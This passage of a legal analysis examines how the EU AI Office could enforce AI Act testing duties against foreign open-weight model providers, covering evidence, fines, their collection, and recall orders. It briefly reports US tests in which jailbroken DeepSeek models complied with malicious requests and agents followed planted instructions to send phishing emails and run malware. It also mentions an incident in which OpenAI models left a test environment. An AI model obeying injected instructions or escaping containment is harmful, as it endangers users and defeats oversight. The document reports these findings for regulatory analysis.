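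The inference is weaker if evaluators find the danger only after months of work. Article 55 requires tests that reflect the state of the art, which for the first release presumably means the state of the art on the release date. A developer could have tested a model conscientiously in March and missed a danger that better tools revealed in October. The AI Office could tell how hard the developer had looked only from the developer's records. The duty to assess and mitigate risks continues after release, so the AI Office could also send the developer its findings and ask for a response, and the developer could then no longer claim not to know about the danger.

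A provider might also argue that the risk was acceptable because other downloadable models already gave the same help. The Act sets no common limit on acceptable risk, so the Commission would have to show that this model made a harmful act easier. That requires comparative tests on several models, which the AI Office can run without anyone's permission if the other models are open-weight too.

The AI Act contains no general rule that lets the Commission draw adverse conclusions about a provider that refuses to answer. Under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, by contrast, if a company withholds information, the Commission may decide the case on the facts available, and the result may be less favourable to the company than if it had cooperated. A similar rule for AI models would help most with the breach that outside testing cannot prove.

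Article 55(2) partly makes up for a lack of cooperation, because a provider that does not follow the Code of Practice must demonstrate its compliance in another way. If it demonstrates nothing, the Commission can hold that against it without proving that no tests took place. The provider could reply that the paragraph only offers an alternative way to show compliance and creates no separate offence. The words "shall demonstrate" favour the Commission, but no court has ruled on this question.

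### Who has tested Chinese models, and what did they find?

In autumn 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), were testing Chinese open-weight models. Stanciuc (2026) reports this in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, based on an article in Politico.

The JRC is comparing the capabilities, limitations and risks of leading models from China, the United States and Europe. It runs the Chinese models on its own secure computers and has not asked their developers for special access or licences. ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, said his agency was testing "a couple" of Chinese open-weight models. Neither body had published results by early December.

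Nothing suggests that either was conducting an evaluation under Article 92, and a Commission official told Politico that safety and security were not the JRC's main focus. The tests therefore prove little about compliance so far, but they show that the Commission already has the equipment and staff to run these models without help from China.

Closed models are harder to obtain. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Euronews also reported the delay in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA has no power to demand access, so it needed the company's agreement. The AI Office could have demanded access under Article 92, but only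 from August, when that power took effect.

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also built software agents on the models and planted malicious instructions in material the agents had to read. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on the American models, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and ran malware.

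CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the findings as a reason to rely on American AI, so its choice of tests and comparisons is worth checking. Because the weights are public, a European laboratory can do this by repeating the tests on the same files.

Such testing does not show which tests a provider ran before release, and DeepSeek's own paper on R1 does not establish this either. In the paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, roughly comparable to a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They acknowledged that users could trick R1 into producing dangerous content and could weaken its protections by fine-tuning, so DeepSeek knew by then of the weakness that CAISI reported. But it had released R1 in January, and the researchers added detail about safety in response to the journal's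 reviewers.

None of this proves a breach of Article 55, because R1 came out before the duties applied and was probably far below the compute threshold. For a systemic-risk model released today, however, the case could depend on the dates of those tests. Publishing the weights does not reveal those dates or the full training process. The undisclosed training process is one reason the EU's foreign-policy research institute, EUISS (2025), does not regard R1 as fully open-source.

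Other testers have looked at political bias. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek inserted official Chinese positions into answers about the war in Ukraine without being asked. It also describes an audit in which the group Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed the Kremlin's claims.

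Seven questions are too few for a firm conclusion, and a biased answer is not the same as a capability for mass manipulation, which is the risk the Code of Practice tells signatories to assess. Still, the result matters for the AI Office because a model that behaves well in English may behave differently in another of the EU's 24 official languages. An English-only evaluation could miss a problem that affects users in Latvia or Bulgaria.

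### Records that stay in China

To find out what a developer tested before release, the AI Office needs the developer's records. In most other fields, the Commission could send inspectors. In April 2024, for example, its officials searched the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, in a foreign subsidies case. But just after Parliament approved the AI Act, the law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out that the Act gives the Commission no direct power to inspect premises, conduct interviews or take statements, except where it acts as a market surveillance authority.

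AI systems are an exception. When a company builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office supervises the chatbot and can use the powers that national authorities have over ordinary products, including inspections. It could in principle inspect the European office of a Chinese developer that offers such a chatbot. But it would be investigating the chatbot, and it might face a challenge if it used the visit to collect evidence about how the developer had tested the model. If a developer has no European office, officials have no premises they may search.

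The Commission can still demand documents that are stored abroad. During the search of Nuctech's offices, officials asked for employees' emails on servers in China. Nuctech objected that handing them over would break Chinese law. In August 2024 the President of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand, reasoning that the Commission must be able to ask for information held outside the EU when it investigates possible breaches of EU law. This was only an interim ruling, but it suggests that a Chinese prohibition will not easily excuse a company from answering. However, Nuctech had two European subsidiaries that the Commission could fine, and a developer without any has less reason to comply.

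The main Chinese rule is Article 36 of the Data Security Law, which took effect in September 2021. It forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. The Chinese term for law enforcement includes enforcement by administrative agencies, so the rule very probably covers requests from the AI Office. "Data" means any recorded information, which clearly includes test logs and risk assessments.

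Under Article 48 of the same law, a company that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to one million yuan, or up to five million (roughly €600,000) if the consequences are serious. In serious cases the authorities can also suspend its business or revoke its licence, and they can fine the managers responsible. The EU's maximum fine of at least €15 million is much larger, but a laboratory in Hangzhou would find the Chinese threat far more credible, so most companies in that position would obey Beijing.

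A developer that wants to cooperate has some lawful options. It can apply for approval, and the AI Office should ask for proof of the application before accepting Article 36 as an excuse. Before any investigation begins, the developer can also give its test results to its authorised representative, which is not a foreign authority. China's separate rules on exporting important data might still apply.

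The simplest option may be for the developer to publish its safety results, as DeepSeek did in *Nature*. Public results are not, in the ordinary sense, a disclosure to a foreign authority. The publication would need to give the dates of the tests and enough detail for others to repeat them. The AI Office could then run the same tests on the public weights and compare the scores. A large discrepancy would be good evidence that the developer's account was misleading, though a close match would not prove that it ran the tests before release.

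### How many investigations can the AI Office handle?

The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, or about one for each company that received a request in August. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office's other 100 or so staff also work on matters unrelated to dangerous capabilities.

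The AI Office has some experience of testing. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the Office was one of three members of an international network of AI safety institutes that ran tests of AI agents' cyberattack skills. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Forkast, a news site, reports that the Office was recruiting about 40 more contract staff in September 2026, but they include lawyers and administrators as well as technologists.

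Critics consider this too few people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The concern is reasonable because uncooperative providers take the most effort, although the figure is a judgement about future workload and outside experts could do part of the work. Officials can check the Model Report of a Code signatory selectively, but if a developer does not respond, the AI Office has to choose the tests, run them itself and build a case that would survive in court. The developer may release two more versions before the AI Office finishes.

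In July 2026 the European Commission announced a call to establish an EU evaluation capacity. It should begin work in 2027 and support the AI Office's regulatory role. Public weights also make it easier for institutes in several countries to share the work, since they can test identical files and compare results. Until the new capacity exists, the AI Office should concentrate on the few near-frontier open-weight models whose developers have published no safety results. It could screen each new release with a short set of automated tests, and reserve fine-tuning and expert red-teaming for the models that score highest.

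## Can a fine be collected from a provider with nothing in the EU?

The Commission can fine a provider that has nothing in the EU, but it probably cannot collect the money unless the provider later brings assets there. Authorities in the member states must enforce the Commission's fines, but Chinese courts almost certainly would not, and courts in most other countries refuse to collect a foreign regulator's penalties. The fine remains a debt, however, and can make it costly for the provider to do business in Europe later.

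### How large can the fine be?

Article 101 allows a fine only if the provider has intentionally or negligently broken a relevant provision of the Act, failed to answer a request for information properly, ignored a measure the Commission requested, or withheld a model from evaluation. The Future of Life Institute thinks the first of these grounds probably covers procedural duties as well as the testing duties.

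In the text published by the European Commission, Article 101 caps fines on all four grounds at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Ignoring a request from the Commission can therefore cost a provider as much as never testing its model. This helps the Commission against a provider that doesn't respond, because an unanswered request is the easiest breach to prove. The rules for AI systems are more lenient about misleading information. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c*, a developer that misleads the AI Office about its chatbot faces a lower maximum fine, which Mishcon de Reya's copy of Article 99 sets at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

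A foreign developer is unlikely to avoid a fine by pleading ignorance of European law. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the Court of Justice held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew which rule it was breaking.

The two ceilings are equal at a turnover of €500 million, since 3% of that is €15 million. For companies with a lower turnover, the maximum stays at €15 million, so it is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is.

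| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | €60,000 | €15 million | 750% |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €15 billion | €450 million | €450 million | 3% |
| €130 billion | €3.9 billion | €3.9 billion | 3% |

Article 99 caps fines on small firms at the lower of the two ceilings, but only for fines under that article. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000 for most breaches as the provider of a high-risk AI system, but up to €15 million as the provider of a model. In practice the Commission could not impose a fine that large for an ordinary breach, because it must consider proportionality, the gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice.

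Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies, but it does not expressly empower the Commission to impose them on model providers. Article 75c expressly gives it that power for AI systems, at up to 5% of average daily income or turnover per day. A developer that refuses to answer questions about its chatbot could therefore owe more each day, but if it refuses to answer questions about its model, the Commission can fine it only once per request.

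### Whose turnover counts?

Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and does not specify whether a provider in a group must count the whole group's turnover. This hardly matters for a stand-alone start-up, which has only its own turnover to count. A minority investor would not normally change that, because even competition law, which defines groups broadly, includes only companies over which the parent has decisive influence.

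Alibaba's maximum fine depends heavily on whether it is based on the provider's turnover or the whole group's. The company's licence for its earlier Qwen models names Alibaba Cloud as the party granting the rights. Alibaba's cloud division had revenue of roughly €15 billion in the year to March 2025, against roughly €130 billion for the whole group. If the division's revenue is a fair guide to the provider's turnover, the maximum fine is about €450 million based on the provider's turnover and €3.9 billion based on the group's.

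*EU AI Act fines penalties explained*, a vendor's guide, assumes that group turnover counts, by analogy with competition and data protection law. This reading makes practical sense because a group could otherwise put its model into a subsidiary with almost no income and never risk a fine above €15 million, although Article 101 requires fines to be dissuasive.

The wording of Article 101, however, suggests that the ceiling depends on the provider's own turnover, not its group's. In *ILVA* (2025), the Court of Justice held that group turnover sets the ceiling for data protection fines. But it was interpreting the word "undertaking", which in EU competition law means an economic unit that may contain several companies, and the GDPR's preamble expressly refers to that meaning. Article 101 does not use the word, although Article 99 does, and the excerpt in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* shows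 that it still did after the 2026 amendments. The amended Article 75 also covers "providers forming part of the same undertaking" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The legislators evidently knew how to refer to a group when they wanted to, so a court may hesitate to multiply a penalty by eight or nine by analogy with *ILVA*.

The Commission could avoid the problem by showing that the parent is the provider. If Alibaba's parent company commissioned Qwen and released it under its own name, the Commission could argue that the turnover in the parent's consolidated accounts is the provider's own. It would need evidence of who runs the project, but this argument seems safer than reading a missing word into Article 101.

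### From decision to payment

The Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider by early December 2026. If it does, the case would go through these steps:

1. The Commission sends its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, and the European Commission's procedural rules limit the reply to 50 pages, not counting annexes. A Chinese developer must translate its supporting documents into an official EU language. It can ask to see the Commission's file, but normally only outside lawyers and experts whom it has named may read the unredacted documents.
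2. The Commission adopts its decision and notifies the provider, which is difficult if the provider has no representative.
3. The provider has two months, plus ten days for distance, to challenge the decision before the General Court, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A challenge does not suspend the duty to pay, though the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee while the case is pending.
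4. If the provider does not pay, the Commission can enforce the decision under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. An authority in the member state where the provider has assets checks that the decision is authentic and attaches an enforcement order. The Commission can then have the assets seized under that state's ordinary civil procedure. National courts can hear complaints about irregular enforcement, but only the EU courts can suspend it.

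The Commission has five years to enforce a fine, counted from the day the decision becomes final. Any step designed to enforce payment, taken by the Commission or by a member state at its request, restarts the five years. If a decision becomes final in November 2027 and a French bailiff tries to seize a bank account at the Commission's request in 2031, the Commission has until 2036. Unlike the period for imposing a fine, this one has no ten-year limit, so the Commission could keep extending it indefinitely.

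Article 299 also spares the Commission a delay that some other regulators face. In Ireland, a court must confirm a data protection fine before it becomes payable. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), the Irish regulator has levied about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million. Much of the unpaid money will probably be collected eventually, because companies such as Google and Meta have large businesses in Ireland. But a provider with nothing in the EU can leave the fine unpaid.

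### Where collection stops

Article 299 works only within the EU, but a company can have assets there without an office. European customers may owe it money for API access, and it may own shares in a subsidiary or an EU trade mark on the name of its model. *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (Kastlová, 2024), written for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), notes that authorities can act against such assets under local law.

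Money in a subsidiary's bank account is harder to collect, because the subsidiary is a separate company and does not owe the provider's fine. The Commission could seize the provider's shares in the subsidiary, but to collect from the subsidiary directly, it would need to show that the subsidiary was also a provider or that the fine covered the whole group, which again depends on whether Article 101 applies to undertakings. This matters in practice because Chinese groups such as Alibaba have European businesses.

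If there are no assets in the EU, the Commission would have to ask a foreign court for help. China offers almost no prospect of success:

- Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025) reports that China has not joined any universal convention on foreign judgments. It lists bilateral treaties with 35 countries, ten of them EU member states, including France, Italy, Spain and Poland. They cover civil and commercial judgments, and a regulator's fine is neither.
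- Where there is no treaty, The Legal 500 explains, a Chinese court may still recognise a foreign civil or commercial judgment on the basis of reciprocity, for instance if the foreign state's law allows recognition of Chinese ones. This does not help with a fine either.
- Global Law Experts describe the same limit in Article 298 of China's Civil Procedure Law, which also lets a court refuse recognition on grounds of sovereignty, security or public interest.

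The EU and China appear to have no treaty under which the fine could be collected. A judgment from the EU's courts in Luxembourg upholding the fine would not help much, because it would still concern a public penalty.

The Commission could try to collect the fine in a third country where the developer has money, such as the United States. Kastlová examined this option because the Dutch authority wanted to collect its fine from LocateFamily.com, the website that had appointed no representative. She concluded that states have no general duty to enforce foreign administrative fines, that most refuse to enforce foreign penal law without a treaty, and that American courts would very probably refuse. American courts ask whether a payment compensates someone or punishes the debtor. An Arizona court once recognised a foreign regulator's claim for investigation costs because it was compensatory, but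 a fine under Article 101 is plainly punitive.

This refusal reflects a general principle rather than hostility to European law. The same principle would protect a newspaper in Paris that a Chinese regulator had fined for breaking China's censorship rules, and few European courts would want to collect that fine. Governments can agree on exceptions, but these are most likely between countries that already trust each other's regulators. A 2026 follow-up study, the EDPB's *Report on International Data Protection Enforcement Cooperation*, focuses on countries whose data protection the EU has formally recognised as adequate, a group that does not include China.

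### The Clearview AI fines

The closest precedent is Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells facial recognition searches to police forces. The company told Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024) that it had no place of business and no customers in the EU. Five European regulators have fined it all the same:

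| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | Over £7.5 million, still under appeal in October 2026 |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2023 | €5.2 million for ignoring the earlier order |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

Clearview's EU fines total €95.7 million, and there is no public sign that it has paid any of them. In 2023 the French regulator confirmed that it had received nothing, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France privacy watchdog fines Clearview again*. EDPB's *Facial recognition* reports that Clearview had two months to prove it had complied with the French order, sent no proof, and received a further penalty, which it also ignored. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reports that Clearview's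 chief legal officer called the later Dutch fine "unlawful" and "unenforceable".

Clearview behaved differently where it had something to lose. In 2024 it settled a privacy case in Illinois on terms that lawyers valued at more than $50 million. It also contested the British fine. When the Court of Appeal heard that case in October 2026, four years after the fine, the parties were still disputing whether the regulator had the power to act, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026).

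Regulators and campaigners then looked for people they could reach. The Dutch authority warned companies that work with Clearview of "hefty fines", Fortune (2024) reported. It also began examining whether it could fine Clearview's directors personally. Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) describes this as a fallback if the fines proved uncollectable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Austrian law makes some data protection breaches a crime, so the managers could face arrest when they travel to Europe if convicted.

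The Commission could not easily copy these measures to enforce the testing duties. Article 101 lets it fine providers but does not mention their directors. A member state could try to create a criminal offence, but the law would probably be challenged because only the Commission enforces the duties on model providers. Threatening customers would also be harder. A Dutch company that used Clearview would itself be processing people's data unlawfully, but a company that builds on an untested model does not break Article 55 by doing so, because the duty falls on the model's provider.

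Still, Clearview is close to the worst case for a regulator, since it claimed to earn nothing in the EU. An open-weight developer that publishes its files and sells nothing to Europeans is in much the same position. But a developer that bills companies in Milan for API access would have to give up that income, or at least route it carefully, to keep it out of the Commission's reach.

### What an unpaid fine still does

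An unpaid fine makes it more expensive to enter the European market later. Suppose the Commission fines a start-up €15 million in 2027, when it has no European business, and the start-up opens an office and a bank account in Paris in 2033. If the Commission has kept the debt enforceable, it can seize the account. The start-up could set up a separate French company instead, but the Commission could then seize its shares in that company. The start-up would probably have to settle the debt before making any serious investment in the EU.

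Customers may also become cautious. A court enforcing the fine could order a European firm to pay the Commission what it owes the provider, and the firm may then worry that the provider will stop serving it. EU procurement law also lets public bodies exclude a bidder guilty of grave professional misconduct, though no court has decided whether releasing an untested model would qualify.

Investors would treat the fine as a liability. A buyer would deduct it from the price of the company, and a company listing its shares would normally have to disclose it. This matters most to a developer that hopes to expand abroad, and may have little effect on a laboratory that relies on Chinese customers and funding from a Chinese parent company.

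The decision could also help people who sue for damages. Kastlová advises regulators who cannot collect a fine to consider referring complainants to the courts, because judgments that compensate victims are more likely to be enforced abroad than penalties. An Italian judgment for damages would at least fall within the kind of dispute that China's treaty with Italy covers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant would still have to prove that a defect in the model caused the harm, and the Commission's findings about missing tests could be useful evidence.

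Kastlová warns, however, that rules nobody can enforce may discredit the law. If Chinese laboratories ignored a series of large fines, the AI Office would look weak, as data protection authorities did after fining Clearview. The Office would do better to start with providers that earn money in the EU. Fining a provider with nothing there makes sense mainly if the company seems likely to want European business within a few years. A detailed public account of what the provider failed to test would probably do more good than increasing the fine by a few million.

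## What can a withdrawal or recall order require?

The Commission can ask a provider to stop supplying a model in the EU and to disable what it has already supplied. It can fine a provider that refuses, but it cannot shut down the model itself. A provider can comply almost completely for a model on its own servers, but for published weights it can do little more than close its download page. Since August 2026 the Commission's procedural rules have also let it order emergency measures, though a court may decide that only the legislators could create that power.

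### From compliance to recall

Under Article 93, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the Commission may request a provider, "where necessary and appropriate", to:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the authorised representative;
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level;
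- restrict the supply of the model on the market, withdraw the model or recall it.

The rules for high-risk AI systems are stricter. According to the European Commission's *Article 83*, a national authority that finds a formal defect in such a system, such as a missing registration, sets the provider a deadline. The authority then restricts, prohibits, recalls or withdraws the system itself, whereas under Article 93 the Commission has to rely on the provider to act.

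A provider is not free to decline the request, because Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring it. Article 93 does not expressly require providers to comply, but the Future of Life Institute derives that duty from their general duty to cooperate under Article 53(3).

### Can the Commission order missing tests?

The Commission's power to request compliance under Article 93 does not extend to Article 55, which contains the testing duties. Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer in Hangzhou to write a copyright policy but not to run the cyberattack tests it has skipped. Summaries of the Act can obscure this limit, as the Future of Life Institute's overview does by referring to the provider's obligations in general.

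The same gap affects incident reports, which Article 55 also requires. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission could ask OpenAI for the facts under Article 91, but it could not demand the missing report under its power to request compliance.

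The power to request mitigation covers Article 55 only in part, though the legislators may have thought it covered the article fully. The Commission must evaluate the model before it can make a request, so it has to do the testing that the provider neglected. The JRC's comparisons of Chinese models do not appear to be Article 92 evaluations, so they could not support a request for mitigation, however alarming their results.

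The Commission can work around the gap, for example by requesting the complete technical documentation required under Article 53. This documentation must include evaluation results, so a provider that has run no tests cannot honestly supply it. The provider could object that Article 53 requires it to record its tests, not to run new ones.

The Commission would be safer requesting that the provider restrict the model until the provider has shown adequate test results. The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model does not depend on a particular article or a prior evaluation, and a temporary restriction is easier to defend than a permanent one. The Commission can also fine the provider for breaching Article 55, but a fine does not produce test results. Legislators could close the gap by adding Article 55 to the list in Article 93.

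### What do "withdraw" and "recall" mean for a model?

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems. Withdrawal is any measure aiming to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall is any measure aiming to return a system to the provider, take it out of service or disable it after deployers have received it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, which includes the 2026 amendments, also limits both definitions to AI systems. An order to "restrict" a model's availability has a clearer basis, because the Act's definition of "making available on the market" covers models too.

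A court would probably apply the definitions to models by analogy, so that withdrawal stops further supply and recall disables what users already have. The final definition of recall includes disabling, which makes it easier to apply to models. In an earlier European Parliament version, reproduced by the digital regulation database Digital Policy Alert, recall meant only returning the system to the provider. Returning a file, unlike returning a physical product, can leave the user with a copy.

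Both definitions cover measures *aiming* at a result, so a provider that takes every reasonable step has complied, even if some people keep using the model. A provider could still argue that the Commission cannot fine it for ignoring a request to withdraw or recall a model, because the Act does not define those terms for models and EU law requires a clear legal basis for penalties. The Commission can avoid this argument by listing the steps it wants and setting a deadline for each.

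Those steps depend on how people get the model:

| Form of supply | To restrict or withdraw the model | To recall it | What changes for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Accept only vetted EU customers, or no new ones | Cut off existing EU customers | Products built on the model stop working until their makers switch to another |
| The developer's own app | Remove the app from EU app stores, or put another model in it | Block the model for people who have already installed the app | The app stops answering, or answers with a different model |
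| Downloadable weights | Delete the files from the developer's pages, or block EU visitors | Ask people to delete their copies, and publish a warning or a safer version | New users must look elsewhere, while existing copies keep working |

A provider can recall a model offered through an API almost at once, because every answer comes from the provider's servers. In a comparable case in June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models after an order from the US Department of Commerce, and users in Europe lost access too (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). Cornelißen advises European developers to build their products so that they can switch models by changing a setting.

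A provider that offers its model through an app can easily sidestep a recall. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have fixed a problem or moved to a different model. If the Commission's request names a single version, the provider can replace it with a closely related one. The Commission already treats all versions from one large pre-training run as the same model, so its requests should cover all of them.

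A provider that has released a model's weights usually does not know who has downloaded them, and the licence gives it little leverage over those users. The Apache 2.0 licence on Alibaba's Qwen3 is expressly irrevocable, and the MIT licence on DeepSeek's V4 models has no clause that lets the developer end it.

Even withdrawal may achieve little if it applies only in the EU. The provider could block European visitors but leave the files available to everyone else, and Europeans could still download them through a VPN, which hides the user's location. The Commission would prefer worldwide deletion, but Article 93 concerns the EU market. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law did not require Google to remove search results worldwide, but also did not forbid authorities to order this. A developer in China would rely heavily on that judgment if the Commission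 asked it to delete its files for users in Brazil.

### Emergency orders

The Commission's fastest tool is Article 5(3) of its Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. It allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, including measures that keep a model off the market. The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight, but it does not have to complete an evaluation first.

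Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration for the measures. Its language versions also differ. The German text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's collection, applies the word "serious" only to damage to health, which would make it easier to act on other grounds. The official versions have equal force, so a court would have to reconcile them.

A provider could argue that the Commission has given itself a power the Act does not contain. The regulation cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act as its legal basis. Those articles authorise detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine, but neither mentions interim measures. The regulation's recitals don't explain the power.

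An implementing act may fill in the details of a law but may not add to it. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), a case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that only the legislators could confer public powers that interfere heavily with fundamental rights. The power to keep a product out of a market of 450 million people looks more like an addition than a detail. The legislators wrote the power to order interim measures into the main regulation in both competition law and the Digital Services Act.

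The Commission's best precedent is *Camera Care* (1980). The competition rules of the time did not mention interim measures, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them because its final decisions might otherwise come too late. The Commission could argue that Article 93 already lets it request a withdrawal and that an interim order only brings this forward. But the old competition rules empowered the Commission to require companies to end an infringement, whereas Article 93 refers only to requests. The provider seems to have the slightly better case. It could make this argument when challenging the first interim order against it, even years after the regulation took effect.

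The Commission may also struggle to punish a provider that ignores an interim order, because Article 101 does not list this as a ground for a fine. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, expressly allows fines for this. The Commission could instead fine the provider for the underlying breach, or send an Article 93 request alongside the order and fine the provider if it ignores the request.

### Could an order arrive before the weights are public?

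An emergency order for an open-weight model is most useful before release, because people around the world could have copies on the first day. A model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2, about a terabyte, takes a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit connection.

If a provider obeys the two-week notification rule, the Commission should normally learn about a large model before or during training. But a developer that decides only after training to release its model in Europe could notify the Commission and publish the weights within the same two weeks. The Commission gets no warning if a provider ignores the rule, and providers normally don't have to notify it about models below the compute threshold. Even a notice sent on time need not include safety test results, so it may not show the Commission that the provider has skipped its tests.

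An alert from the scientific panel would probably come too late as well. According to the Future of Life Institute, the panel can issue one only if a majority of its 60 experts (at least 31) agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

The Commission may not be able to forbid a planned release, even if it knows about the release in advance. The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market".

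The difficulty is greater with a foreign developer, which becomes a provider under the Act only when it places a model on the EU market. Before then, it may not have committed the infringement that Article 5(3) requires. The Commission could reply that a power to *prevent* a model from reaching the market is pointless if it applies only after release.

The Commission is in a much better position if the developer already offers the same model to Europeans through an API but has not yet published the weights. The developer is then clearly a provider, and the AI Office can test the model before anyone outside the company has a copy. The Office should therefore look first at newly launched models whose developers have announced that they will release the weights.

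### Binding commitments

In a structured dialogue with the AI Office, the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer to mitigate a systemic risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A developer could promise, for example, to withhold the weights of its next model until it has run an agreed set of cyberattack tests and fixed the problems they reveal. Once binding, the promise would commit the developer to tests that the Commission may have no direct power to request.

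The Commission has used a similar power under the Digital Services Act against TikTok, which had a Chinese parent company. In April 2024 it threatened to suspend a programme that rewarded users of the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain for watching videos. TikTok suspended the programme itself within days. It also promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that promise binding in August. But TikTok had millions of European users to lose, and a developer that earns nothing in the EU has less reason to offer commitments or keep them.

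The implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen a case if the provider breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the model's systemic risk changes significantly. Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would probably still have to prove the original breach.

### Proportionality and the courts

The words "necessary and appropriate" reflect the general principle of EU law that an authority must choose the least restrictive measure that will work. If API filters would contain a risk, the Commission should request them before asking for the model's withdrawal. Pandit suggests that regulators could also require a provider to restrict a model's internet access until the provider has solved the safety problems.

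The principle gives an open-weight provider an unusual defence. If thousands of people already have the weights, it can argue that closing its download page achieves nothing. That argument should not be enough on its own, because a measure only has to contribute to its aim, and removing the main source makes the model harder to find for people who don't yet have it. But the defence grows stronger as unofficial copies multiply, which is another reason for the Commission to act early.

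Article 94 of the Act gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment before taking it. If the matter is too urgent for that, the Commission must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. The 21-day minimum and access to the Commission's file apply only to proceedings for a fine.

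The urgency clause in Article 5(3) closely resembles the exception for urgent cases in the Market Surveillance Regulation. The provider can therefore also argue against interim orders on the ground that the clause only allows a hearing to be skipped and does not grant a power to ban a model.

The procedural rules do not set out how a provider can challenge a request or an interim order, so the EU treaties apply. A provider can ask the General Court to annul a measure that changes its legal position. An Article 93 request probably does, because ignoring it can lead to a fine. The measure remains in force during the case unless the court suspends it. To get a suspension, the provider must show a plausible case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm, and the court weighs the provider's interests against the public's.

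Courts do not readily grant large companies a suspension. In 2023, Amazon won a suspension of its duty under the Digital Services Act to publish a register of advertisements, but the Vice-President of the Court of Justice overturned that suspension in 2024 because the legislators' aims outweighed Amazon's interests. A provider whose model might help someone build a weapon would probably not get a suspension either.

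### What has the Commission said and done?

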